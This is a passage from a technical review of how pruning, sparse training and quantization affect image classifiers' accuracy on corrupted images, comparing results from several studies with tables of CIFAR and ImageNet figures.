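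The average isn't a safe sparsity either, because the potential varies so much between corruptions. As ResNet20 gets sparser, its accuracy changes in nearly the same way on JPEG-compressed images as on clean ones, while its potential under Gaussian, impulse and shot noise is at or near zero. A ResNet20 pruned to 66.7% would exceed the half-point margin on some corruptions and stay well inside it on others. The "lowest" column is a better guide when the corruptions can't be predicted. WRN16-8 stands out in that column because even at 90% sparsity it is about as accurate as its parent on every corruption tested.

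A separate experiment with random pixel noise had similar results. As the noise grew stronger, the potential of ResNet20 fell quickly to zero, although a person could still recognise the pictures easily. But the potential of WRN16-8 hardly changed under any of the pruning methods. The weakness on noise that Hooker and colleagues found in ResNet-50 therefore also appears in much smaller networks pruned in a different way, but not in every network.

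### How solid are the zeros?

A prune potential of 0% doesn't show that pruning did serious damage, because a network that loses 0.6 points at every sparsity gets the same score as one that loses 15. Liebenwein and colleagues tested margins from 0 to 5 points on ResNet20 and found that wider margins raised the potential but left large differences between corruptions.

Chance also affects these results. Each CIFAR-10 figure averages three runs, and DenseNet22's lowest potential of 24.9% has a standard deviation of 35.2. Two runs at zero and one at about 75% would produce those numbers. Taking the lowest value over many corruptions increases the effect of chance, because one unlucky measurement can pull it down. The reported standard deviations for ImageNet are all zero, which suggests a single run per network. The ImageNet runs also stopped at around 80–90% sparsity, so the true clean potential,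 and the gap between clean and corrupted images, may be larger than the table shows.

The difference in excess error, which subtracts the accuracy lost on clean images from the accuracy lost on corrupted ones, shows the size of the damage better. For ResNet20, averaged over all corruptions, it rose with sparsity to a little over 2 points for weight pruning and about 3 for filter pruning. The same calculation for the 12 corruptions in the ResNet-50 study gives 0.8 points at 70% sparsity and a little over 3 at 90%. The average extra loss at high sparsity is therefore a few points in both studies, although they used different networks, pruning schedules and severities. The extra loss is much larger on noise, at about 10 points for ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity.

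Liebenwein and colleagues fitted a straight line to the difference in excess error against sparsity for each network. Most of the lines slope upwards, but the team found little relationship for WRN16-8 and ResNet101 and concludes that these two networks have more weights than they need. The evidence for ResNet101 is mixed, because its weight-prune potential drops to zero on at least one corruption and its average filter-prune potential falls by almost 20 points.

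Retraining makes the excess-error results harder to interpret. The pruned networks had trained for much longer than their parents, and many were slightly more accurate on clean images. After VGG16 lost 98% of its weights, its error on clean images was one percentage point lower than its parent's. If its error on corrupted images had stayed the same, the difference in excess error would still have been +1 point, even though the network had not got worse on either kind of image. Prune potential doesn't have this problem, because it compares the pruned network directly with its parent on the corrupted images. The extra training may also have reduced error on corrupted images, in which case the potentials understate the effect of removing weights.

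### Weight pruning and filter pruning

Filter pruning makes a network run faster on any chip, so engineers may well prefer it to weight pruning. But Liebenwein and colleagues found that filter-pruned networks were more error-prone than weight-pruned ones on all the corruptions they tested. They suggest that removing whole filters is a harder problem, so the pruned network preserves less of the original network's behaviour.

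Much of filter pruning's disadvantage is already present on clean images, where ResNet18 can lose 86% of its weights under weight pruning but only 14% under filter pruning. Across the eight networks in the table, corruption lowers the average prune potential by similar amounts, about 12 points for weight pruning and 11 for filter pruning. Filter pruning has the larger fall in five of the networks, but DenseNet22 has a higher filter-prune potential on corrupted images (58.2%) than on clean ones (47.4%). The averages may understate corruption's effect on filter pruning, because a low clean potential leaves less room for a fall. Still, they give little reason to think that corruption reduces the potential of filter pruning much more than that of weight pruning.

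The rule for choosing weights also seems to matter less than one might expect. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the experiments with a method that multiplies each weight's size by the activation it receives, measured on a small batch of sample images. This protects small weights that carry strong signals. The average potential of ResNet20 on corrupted images was 70.4% with this method and 66.7% with plain magnitude pruning, a difference close to the variation between runs. The two methods were practically equal for VGG16, and the more elaborate one did worse for ResNet18 (57.8% against 63.6%). For filters, the more elaborate method often did better. It raised the potential of WRN16-8 from 75.7% to 86.6%, only 0.3 points below its potential on clean images.

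### Similar decisions, different accuracy

Liebenwein and colleagues found that pruned networks still behave much like their parent network, even when they lose accuracy under noise. For each of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, they removed the least informative pixels one by one until only the 10% that mattered most to the parent's decision remained. The pruned networks could still classify the image confidently from those pixels, but a separately trained dense network could not. The result also held when they chose the pixels from corrupted images, but not for extremely sparse networks.

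The researchers then added random noise to 1,000 test images, a hundred times each, and compared the labels the networks assigned. Pruned networks agreed with their parent more often than a separately trained dense network did, though agreement declined as sparsity rose. A pruned network can resemble its parent more closely than a separately trained dense network does and still make more mistakes on noisy images, so an engineer can't use agreement with the parent as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

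All of these results are for networks trained on clean images. When the researchers included some corruptions in training and retraining, the networks regained most of the lost potential, even on corruptions they had not been trained on.

### Later tests on convolutional networks

The 2023 study *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* comes closest to a replication on ImageNet. It prunes a ResNet-50 to 95% sparsity with AC/DC, a method that alternates between sparse and dense training phases so that removed weights can regularly return. After 1,000 passes through the data, this network reached 77.5% clean accuracy, slightly more than the dense ResNet-50 of Hooker and colleagues. However, dense networks trained with the study's recipe did better than the sparse one on ImageNet-C corruptions at the mildest severity, the only one tested.

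This comparison supports the claim that very sparse networks are less accurate on corrupted images. It is weaker evidence that they lose more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, because it doesn't subtract the difference in clean accuracy.

*Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It measures the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10-C at each of the five corruption severities as more weights, filters or channels are removed. Weight pruning didn't reduce the accuracy of VGG-19 or ResNet-110, and filter pruning didn't reduce that of VGG-16 or ResNet-110. In general, weight- and filter-pruned networks did as well as their unpruned versions or better. Channel pruning didn't reduce VGG-19's accuracy either, but ResNet-164 began to lose accuracy at all five severities once about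 60% of its channels had been removed.

The 2024 results conflict with the 2021 results most directly for ResNet-110, whose average weight-prune potential fell from 96.3% to 77.9%. The choice of measure may explain part of the conflict. Average accuracy can stay flat while a network loses several points on noise and gains a little on other corruptions, and a one-point loss is hard to see on a curve but is twice the half-point loss that prune potential allows. The networks may also have been trained differently. Whatever the reason, the 2024 results make it hard to argue that pruning generally lowers accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The evidence that pruning does extra harm on corrupted images is stronger at very high sparsity on ImageNet, and strongest for noise.

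### Vision transformers and one-shot pruning

The networks discussed so far are all convolutional. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Some newer pruning methods, known as one-shot pruning, remove weights from a large trained network in a single step, with little or no retraining. Few studies appear to have tested pruned vision transformers or one-shot pruning on common corruptions. A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no clear ImageNet-scale replication of the two original studies for either, though one may exist.

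Recent pruning papers often use "robustness" to mean something other than accuracy on corrupted images. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), it means how much clean ImageNet accuracy remains after deleting whole layers. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) studies a model trained on images and captions. In that paper, pruning means dropping parts of the image from the computation, and robustness means accuracy on the group of images the model classifies least accurately. The paper describes an earlier observation about this kind of pruning on corrupted images as preliminary and specific to one dataset.

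Two papers come closer to answering this question. *S2AP* (2025) proposes a refinement for pruning networks that must withstand adversarial attacks, and includes a small test on corruptions at severity 3. The test is meant to compare pruning methods with and without the refinement, not to measure how much accuracy pruning loses. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) applies magnitude pruning to two convolutional networks and two vision transformers and measures how well they align with human perception on 17 sets of distorted images. Alignment was generally more stable in the smaller models as sparsity rose. This is surprising if spare weights protect a network, but alignment with human perception isn't the same as accuracy, and four networks are too few to separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

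The most detailed recent evidence on pruned vision transformers is indirect. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, mainly with a method called Wanda. Like the more elaborate weight-pruning method above, Wanda scores each weight by its size and the activation it receives. Zhang then gave most of the pruned networks some further training. At 70% sparsity, their clean accuracy stayed within a few points of the dense network's 83.7%, and at 90% it fell to about 62%.

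Zhang then replaced a random 10% of each network's internal activations with average values. The dense network kept 76% of its accuracy. A dense control given the same extra training kept 74%, so the extra training did little harm. The networks at 70% sparsity kept only 50–55%, and those at 90% kept 1–2%. Pruning therefore made the networks much more sensitive to disrupted activations, even at a sparsity where clean accuracy still looked good.

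Noise in an image also disturbs a network's activations, but in a different pattern, so this doesn't establish that pruned transformers fail on noisy images. Zhang also tested the networks on images with pixels deleted in random order. As more pixels were deleted, pruned networks were less confident in their original answer than dense ones. At 90% sparsity, some of that difference may come from the pruned networks' lower confidence on intact images (0.59, against 0.89 for the dense control with the same training). The test also measures confidence rather than accuracy, and a network can become less confident without changing its answer.

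## Why do some sparse networks match or beat dense ones on corrupted images?

*How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019) reported an early case of sparse networks beating dense ones on corrupted images. After training on handwritten digits, networks with sparse layers classified noisy test digits significantly better than fully dense networks did. Digits are easy to classify and noise is only one kind of corruption, but researchers have since found similar results on photographs, averaged over all the standard corruptions.

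These results seem to contradict the losses that Hooker and colleagues and Liebenwein and colleagues found. Much of the disagreement is probably because some networks have more weights to spare for their task than others, although differences in training make this hard to prove.

### Six ways to prune the same network

*A Winning Hand*, a 2021 paper from a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the main challenge to the view that pruning makes classifiers fragile. The team suspected that earlier losses in robustness came from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks that were too small before pruning. They hypothesized that a suitable method can compress a network with enough surplus weights while roughly maintaining or improving its accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

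This is hard to refute as it stands, because one can blame any failure on the method or on the size of the network. The experiments are more informative, since they name both. The team compared six methods, all of which remove single weights and can take more from some layers than from others:

- Fine-tuning: train the dense network for 160 epochs (passes through the training images), remove the smallest weights in one step, and train the rest for 40 more epochs at the low learning rate that the first training ended with.
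- Gradual magnitude pruning: prune during a single training run, as Hooker and colleagues did.
- Weight rewinding: train the network fully and remove the smallest 20% of the remaining weights. Set the surviving weights back to the values they had early in training (around epoch 12), reset the learning rate to match, and train again. Repeat until the network is sparse enough.
- Learning rate rewinding: follow the same loop, but reset only the learning rate, as Liebenwein and colleagues did.
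- Edge-popup: start with random weights and never train them. Use the training images only to learn which weights to remove. In these experiments every weight starts at plus or minus a constant, so one bit is enough to store it.
- Biprop: search a random network in the same way, but start from ordinary random weights and round them to two values during the search.

Gradual magnitude pruning removes most of the weights early. If the target sparsity is $s_f$ and a fraction $p$ of the pruning period has passed, the sparsity is

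$$s = s_f\left(1 - (1-p)^3\right).$$

Halfway through the pruning period, a network with a target sparsity of 90% is already 79% sparse. The rewinding methods take more rounds, each of which keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so a network needs 10 rounds to reach 89% sparsity and 13 to reach about 95%.

The team used each method to prune five VGG- and ResNet-style networks to five sparsities (50%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%), and trained five copies of every combination on clean CIFAR-10 images. They measured corruption accuracy on the 15 main corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning lowered corruption accuracy relative to the dense networks, especially at high sparsity. The two rewinding methods moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Edge-popup and biprop improved accuracy on corrupted images more, but sometimes slightly reduced it on clean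 ones.

The team shows these results as graphs, but gives exact accuracies for further experiments on ResNet-18. In those experiments, the dense network correctly classifies 95.1% of clean images and 73.7% of corrupted ones. The table shows the change from those figures in percentage points.

| Method | Clean, 80% sparse | Clean, 90% | Clean, 95% | Corrupted, 80% sparse | Corrupted, 90% | Corrupted, 95% |
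|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −2.2 | −5.7 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Weight rewinding | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Learning rate rewinding | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Edge-popup | −0.7 | −1.0 | −2.4 | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.3 |
| Biprop | −1.0 | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.6 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

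Learning rate rewinding does best, improving accuracy on both clean and corrupted images at every sparsity. More unusually, edge-popup at 90% sparsity loses a point of accuracy on clean images but gains more than two on corrupted ones. The paper describes similar results for other networks as improved "effective robustness", although it doesn't fit a line to the results of dense networks, which this measure normally requires.

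The team classes both fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning as methods that harm robustness, but on ResNet-18 the two behave very differently. At 95% sparsity, fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 1.7 points on clean images and 5.7 on corrupted ones, the same pattern of hidden damage that Hooker and colleagues found. Gradual magnitude pruning lowers accuracy slightly less on corrupted images than on clean ones at all three sparsities, so the network is a little less accurate overall but shows no sign of extra fragility.

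The methods compared differ in more than how they prune, because the team tuned the training settings separately for each one. The team also used the standard ResNet-18 for rewinding, while the other methods and the dense baseline used a variant that the team found more accurate and robust. This difference is more likely to have reduced the measured benefit of rewinding than to have produced it.

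Accuracy on corrupted images also depends on how the removed weights are spread across layers. The team tried a second version of edge-popup that removes the same share of weights from every layer, whereas the version in the table lets that share vary. On a ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, the second version had a corruption accuracy of 76.7%, compared with 74.4% for the version in the table. But on a ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity, it reached only 70.9%, below both the dense network (74.4%) and the version in the table (76.6%).

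*A Winning Hand* lists the dense ResNet-18 at 358 megabits and the edge-popup and biprop versions with 95% sparsity at 0.56 megabits, about 640 times smaller. The smaller figure counts only the surviving weights. By a rough calculation, recording which 5% survived would take about 3 more megabits, making the compressed networks about 100 times smaller than the dense one. Achieving the theoretical savings would also take specialized hardware, according to the paper.

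### Networks that are sparse throughout training

Dynamic sparse training avoids the dense network altogether. A typical version works like this:

1. Choose a random set of connections to be active, and set the rest to zero.
2. Train the active weights for a few hundred or a few thousand steps.
3. Remove the active weights that are closest to zero.
4. Activate the same number of connections elsewhere, and go back to step 2.

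At 40% sparsity, a layer with 1,000 possible connections has 600 active ones. If step 3 removes the 60 smallest, step 4 activates 60 others, so the layer still has 600. Over many cycles, the network uses far more connections than are active at any one time.

*Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested several algorithms of this kind. SET activates new connections at random. RigL activates those with the largest gradients, whose weights would affect the training loss most if changed. MEST starts with slightly more weights than its target and gradually removes the extra ones. GraNet starts much denser and removes more connections than it activates until it reaches the target.

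They hypothesize that dynamic sparse training at low sparsity makes a network more robust to corruption than dense training does. The table below shows how many percentage points of corruption accuracy the algorithms gain over a dense network when they choose new connections by gradient. ImageNet-C-bar contains ten corruptions that look unlike those in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-3DCC applies corruptions that follow the three-dimensional layout of the scene. DeiT is a vision transformer, and the other networks are convolutional.

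| Test set | Network | Sparsity | Dense accuracy | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 40% | 73.3% | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet34 | 40% | 51.7% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.4% | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet50 | 10% | 38.4% | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| ImageNet-C-bar | ResNet50 | 10% | 40.4% | +1.1 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
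| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet50 | 10% | 43.6% | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base | 10% | 54.7% | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Wu and colleagues write that every algorithm beats dense training in every scenario, but GraNet only ties on CIFAR-10-C, and most of the other gains are below one point. Nearly all the differences have the same sign, but this is weaker evidence than 21 separate confirmations would be, because the algorithms in each row share a dense baseline and the three ResNet50 rows use the same architecture trained on the same data. There are only five combinations of network and training set, so one unusually weak dense run could make several entries positive at once. Wu and colleagues ran the CIFAR and TinyImageNet experiments three times but mention no repeats for ImageNet.

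The gains also depend on the sparsity. On CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, the sparse networks generally did better than the dense ones at sparsities from 30% to 70%. On CIFAR-10-C, they did better only at some sparsities, including the 40% shown in the table.

The paper doesn't list these classifiers' accuracies on clean images, so we can't subtract the change in clean accuracy from the gains on corrupted images. The closest substitute is accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a second set of ordinary photographs of the ImageNet classes. The dense ResNet50 classifies 71.8% of these correctly, and the sparse ones between 71.6% and 72.1%. Clean accuracy therefore probably changed very little, which suggests that the gains on corrupted images, if real, aren't due to a generally better network.

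Most of the benefit is on noise. With MEST at 10% sparsity, ResNet50's accuracy on the most severe Gaussian and impulse noise was nearly 25% higher than the dense network's. This gain is relative, and the dense network's accuracy was probably very low. If it got 8% of such images right, the sparse network would get about 10% right. Hooker and colleagues found the opposite at 90% sparsity, where noise caused by far the largest losses, so the effect of sparsity on a given corruption may reverse as sparsity increases.

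Another experiment suggests that the benefit of sparsity overlaps with that of ordinary regularization. Mixup, a standard regularization technique, trains a network on blends of two images. Without mixup, SET beat dense training on CIFAR-100-C by 0.9 points. With mixup, both networks improved by two to three points and SET's lead shrank to 0.2. Wu and colleagues call mixup and sparse training complementary, but the smaller lead suggests that mixup already provides most of what sparsity adds.

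The networks in the ImageNet experiments are also barely smaller than dense ones. At 10% sparsity, ResNet50 keeps 23.0 million of its 25.6 million weights and needs 5% fewer operations per image. These savings are theoretical, because the researchers simulated sparsity by multiplying the weights by a mask.

Storage may not improve either. The simplest way to record which weights are active is a map with one bit per weight. If the weights take 8 bits each, removing 10% of them saves 0.8 bits per weight on average, less than the one bit the map adds, so the file gets slightly larger. At 40% sparsity, the file shrinks by about 27%, while going from 32 to 8 bits per weight saves 75%. For the engineer with the roadside camera, dynamic sparse training at 10% sparsity might produce a slightly better network, but it won't make a large network fit on a small chip.

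### Moderate pruning after training

*Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* also provides evidence that pruning can be harmless. Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein found that most pruned networks did at least as well on CIFAR-10-C as their unpruned versions. For weight pruning, they trained a network for 160 epochs, removed the smallest weights and trained for another 40 epochs at the final learning rate. This is nearly the same fine-tuning recipe that did so badly in *A Winning Hand*.

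The two results are consistent when sparsity is taken into account. Mitra and colleagues removed at most 70% of the weights. In the Livermore experiments, ResNet-18 pruned with fine-tuning lost only 0.1 points of corruption accuracy at 80% sparsity, and serious losses began at 90%. Neither study gives much reason to worry about removing up to about three-quarters of the weights of an ordinary CIFAR network.

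The filter-pruning result for ResNet-110 is weaker evidence than its pruning ratio suggests. The ratio is the share of filters removed from the pruned layers, and the researchers pruned only the first layer of each block in the first third of the network, where the layers are narrowest. On the usual ResNet-110 design, removing 70% of those filters removes less than 4% of the network's weights, so it would be surprising if this did much harm. The VGG-16 result is more informative because the pruned layers contain most of the network's weights. But the researchers picked those layers because earlier work had shown that they could lose many filters without reducing accuracy on clean images.

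In channel pruning, a penalty during training pushes the scaling factors of less useful channels towards zero, and the researchers then remove the channels with the smallest factors across the whole network. Only ResNet-164 lost accuracy on corrupted images after channel pruning. Mitra and colleagues suggest that networks with more channels per layer may be more likely to stay robust.

In their abstract, they claim that pruning "substantially improves" corruption robustness, but in their list of findings they claim only that it has no negative impact. The weaker claim fits the results better, though ResNet-164 is an exception even to that.

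### How much of the gain comes from extra training?

Learning rate rewinding had the best results in *A Winning Hand*, but it also trains for far longer than the dense network. If a full training run takes $T$ epochs, and each of $n$ later rounds restarts at epoch $r$, the total is

$$(n+1)\,T - n\,r.$$

For ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, this is 14 × 160 − 13 × 12, or 2,084 epochs. The dense network trained for 160.

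The team tested how much this matters by changing fine-tuning into learning rate rewinding one step at a time, always at 95% sparsity. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 68.0% accuracy on corrupted images. Fine-tuning for longer raised this to 70.9%, and also resetting the learning rate at the start of fine-tuning raised it to 72.6%. Spreading the pruning over four or more rounds brought it to at least 75%, above the dense network's 73.7%.

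The researchers conclude that the biggest benefit comes from combining rewinding with several rounds of pruning. But every round adds almost another full training run, so a network pruned in four rounds has trained for about 750 epochs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of removing weights gradually from the effect of training longer with repeated restarts. Separating them would require training a dense ResNet-18 with the same restarts but without removing any weights. If that network also reached 75% or 76%, the gain would not be due to pruning.

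However, extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Edge-popup and biprop need only a single training run, yet they beat the dense ResNet-18 on corrupted images at 80% and 90% sparsity. The dynamically sparse networks of Wu and colleagues also had no additional epochs, although their gains are much smaller. In *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, longer training on ImageNet improved the corruption accuracy of sparse networks but not of dense ones. If that also holds on CIFAR-10, the missing comparison with dense networks trained for longer would probably give similar results.

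Extra training does not always protect a network either. Liebenwein and colleagues' small ResNet20 also went through repeated full training runs and still became less accurate under noise, while their wide WRN16-8 lost hardly any accuracy. Both networks went through the same procedure, so the difference must have come from the networks themselves.

### Spare capacity

ResNet20 has only about 270,000 weights, while WRN16-8 has about 11 million, so the larger network may be able to lose most of its weights and still have enough left to deal with corrupted images. The Livermore team makes this argument about Liebenwein and colleagues' results. The team's own results allow a better test because they cover the same methods applied to networks of four sizes. The table shows how many percentage points of corruption accuracy each network gains or loses at 95% sparsity, compared with its dense version.

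| Network | Weights before pruning | Weight rewinding | Learning rate rewinding | Edge-popup | Biprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | −0.1 | +0.9 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | +0.6 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | +0.9 | +1.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-18 | 44.7 million | +1.6 | +2.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

The smallest network does worst with every method, and the largest does best with all but edge-popup. The most useful comparison is between ResNet-18 and WideResNet-18, which differ only in that the second is twice as wide. All four methods do better on the wider network, by 1 to 2 points or slightly less.

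At 90% sparsity, the advantage of width nearly disappears. Learning rate rewinding gains 2.4 points on ResNet-18 and 2.2 on WideResNet-18, and edge-popup gains 2.3 and 1.9. This is consistent with spare capacity being the explanation, since extra width should matter little while both networks have more weights than they need, and matter more once the narrower one begins to run out.

The percentage of weights removed can be a misleading guide to whether a network is short of capacity. A ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity still has about 560,000 weights, twice as many as an unpruned ResNet20.

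The number of weights isn't a complete measure of spare capacity, though. VGG16 has about 15 million weights, more than WRN16-8, yet it lost much more of its prune potential on corrupted images. Most of VGG16's weights are in its last layers, which process very small feature maps when the input is a CIFAR image. Many of these weights may do nothing useful on any image, in which case their number is a poor guide to how well the network can cope with noise.

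Accuracy on clean images also doesn't measure spare capacity. VGG16 and WRN16-8 could both lose 98% of their weights and stay within Liebenwein and colleagues' half-point margin on clean images, and the difference between them showed only on corrupted images. Without an independent measure, "spare capacity" risks becoming a name for whatever the robust networks have. The idea predicts well when two networks differ only in width, but much less reliably when their designs differ.

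The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement here too. *A Winning Hand* averages accuracy over 15 corruptions, which can hide a loss on noise that would reduce the prune potential to zero.

### Wider and sparser with the same number of weights

If surplus weights protect a network, an engineer who can store only two million weights might do better to prune a very large network hard than to prune a smaller one lightly. Wu and colleagues cite Timpl and colleagues (2022) for a similar finding, that sparse networks whose connections stayed fixed during training could become more robust when they were made wider and deeper to compensate for the missing weights.

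The Livermore accuracies allow a similar comparison, although the team doesn't point it out. ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity and WideResNet-18 at 95% both keep about 2.2 million weights.

| Method | ResNet-18, 80% sparse: clean | WideResNet-18, 95% sparse: clean | ResNet-18, 80% sparse: corrupted | WideResNet-18, 95% sparse: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight rewinding | 94.9% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 76.2% |
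| Learning rate rewinding | 95.6% | 95.8% | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| Edge-popup | 94.4% | 93.8% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| Biprop | 94.1% | 93.3% | 74.3% | 76.0% |

The wider and sparser network is 1.4 to 1.8 points better on corrupted images with all four methods. For the rewinding methods, this could be because the wider network went through 13 rounds of training and pruning instead of 7. That explanation doesn't apply to edge-popup and biprop, where the wider network does better on corrupted images despite being slightly worse on clean ones.

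A wider network doesn't always help. When edge-popup and biprop remove the same share of weights from every layer, the wider network is 1.1 points worse with edge-popup and no better with biprop. A deeper network doesn't clearly help either. ResNet-50 at 95% sparsity and ResNet-18 at 90% have nearly the same number of weights, and the difference in their accuracy on corrupted images ranges from −0.4 to +1.0 points, depending on the method.

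Although the two networks have the same number of weights, the wider network needs more working memory to process an image because each of its layers produces twice as many channels. On a chip that can't skip zeros, it also needs about four times as many operations. The comparison is therefore most relevant to devices that are limited by storage and whose hardware can handle irregular sparsity.

### From CIFAR to ImageNet

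All of the heavily pruned networks in this section that beat their dense versions classify small images into a few classes. *A Winning Hand* has no ImageNet experiments. Wu and colleagues report a large gain at 95–97% sparsity, from 20% accuracy to between 23% and 27%, but for a simple network that classifies small corrupted pictures of clothing. Their ImageNet networks are only 10% sparse.

Gradual magnitude pruning gives the most direct comparison between the two datasets because the Livermore team and Hooker and colleagues both used it. At 90% sparsity, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 loses 1.1 points on clean images and 0.8 on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 on ImageNet loses 4.1 points on clean images and an average of 7.3 on corrupted ones, although it starts with about twice as many weights. Since both networks were pruned with the same basic method, the choice between "traditional" and rewinding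 methods can't explain why only the ImageNet network became fragile.

The difficulty of the task probably explains much of the difference between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and much larger, more varied images, so a network of a given size should have fewer weights to spare. The larger loss of accuracy on clean ImageNet images supports this explanation. But the two studies also differ in their networks, training schedules and corruptions, and neither team pruned the same network on both datasets.

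A similar pattern appears within CIFAR-10 when the pruning method is cruder. With fine-tuning, the accuracy lost on corrupted images minus the accuracy lost on clean ones is −0.4 points at 80% sparsity, 1.2 at 90% and 4.0 at 95%. For Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the same difference is 0.8 points at 70% and 3.2 at 90%. In both cases the difference is small at first and then grows quickly, but on ImageNet the growth starts at a lower sparsity. A better pruning method, a larger network and an easier task may all raise the sparsity at which it starts.

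Some of the ImageNet evidence fits this account. With weight pruning, but not filter pruning, Liebenwein and colleagues' ResNet101 lost much less of its prune potential on corrupted images than the smaller ResNet18. But better training alone may not be enough. In *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization*, a 95% sparse ResNet-50 still did worse than dense networks on corrupted images after 1,000 epochs.

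## Does lower numerical precision make classifiers more fragile?

To avoid the losses from heavy pruning, an engineer can keep all of a network's weights and store each one with fewer bits. For convolutional networks on ImageNet, quantizing to 8 bits with retraining lowers accuracy on corrupted images by at most about one percentage point, and quantizing to 4 bits lowers it by about two points on average. At 2 bits, most networks fail to train, and the few that succeed lose 6 to 11 points.

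These figures are for quantization-aware training (QAT). Most of the experiments below on post-training quantization (PTQ), which involves no retraining, didn't use the standard corruptions, so they are less direct evidence.

### Retraining at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits

In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) quantized four ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two networks suited to small devices, MobileNetV2 and RegNetX-600M. They applied three quantization-aware training (QAT) methods at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, starting from the same full-precision (32-bit) network for each architecture, and tested the quantized networks on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities.

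The three methods differ mainly in how they choose the range of the activations. For an activation $a$ and bit width $b$, with $n = 2^b - 1$, the rounded values are

$$\hat{a}_{\text{DoReFa}} = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{round}\big(n \cdot \text{clamp}(a; 0, 1)\big),$$

$$\hat{a}_{\text{PACT}} = \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\text{round}\Big(\frac{n}{\alpha} \cdot \text{clamp}(a; 0, \alpha)\Big),$$

$$\hat{a}_{\text{LSQ}} = s \cdot \text{round}\big(\text{clamp}(a/s; 0, n)\big).$$

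DoReFa always clips activations to the range from 0 to 1. PACT learns the upper limit $\alpha$ during training, and LSQ learns the step $s$ between neighbouring levels. At 2 bits, DoReFa turns an activation of 1.7 into 1. With a learned limit of 2.4, PACT has levels at 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, so 1.7 becomes 1.6. LSQ with a step of 0.8 gives the same result, but LSQ learns its step from values throughout the range, while PACT learns its limit only from activations above that limit. LSQ also learns a step for the weights, while PACT quantizes weights with DoReFa's method.

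The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy with LSQ and the average change from full precision, calculated here from the paper's accuracies. The averages cover 11 quantized networks at 8, 6 and 4 bits, but only three at 2 bits.

| Bit width | ResNet-50 with LSQ: clean | ResNet-50 with LSQ: corrupted | Average change: clean | Average change: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.63% | 40.37% | – | – |
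| 8 | 77.54% | 40.06% | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| 6 | 77.36% | 40.04% | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| 4 | 76.99% | 39.48% | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 69.83% | 29.64% | −6.9 | −8.9 |

At 8 bits, 10 of the 11 networks are slightly more accurate on clean images than their full-precision originals, but all 11 are less accurate on corrupted ones, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. A test on clean images would therefore miss this small loss.

Coarser rounding may not cause this loss. Going from 8 to 6 bits makes the levels four times as far apart, but corruption accuracy hardly changes. ResNet-18 also loses the same 1.1 points at 8 bits with all three methods, which suggests a shared cause, such as the additional training on clean images or a difference in image preparation. The quantized networks were also more sensitive to a change of image-resizing software, about equally at 8 and 4 bits. A full-precision network with the same extra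 training would show how much of the loss is due to quantization, but Xiao and colleagues list no such network.

At 4 bits, the accuracy loss on corrupted images ranges from 0.9 points for ResNet-50 with LSQ to 3.5 points for MobileNetV2 with PACT. MobileNetV2 also loses over two points on clean images, so lower precision seems to hurt compact networks more.

At 2 bits, nine of the 12 networks failed to converge. ResNet-18 with PACT, for example, reached a clean accuracy of only 2.6%. The averages in the table's bottom row cover only the three networks that converged, so they understate the risk of choosing 2 bits. But very low precision doesn't always fail, since networks with biprop's two-valued weights often did well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

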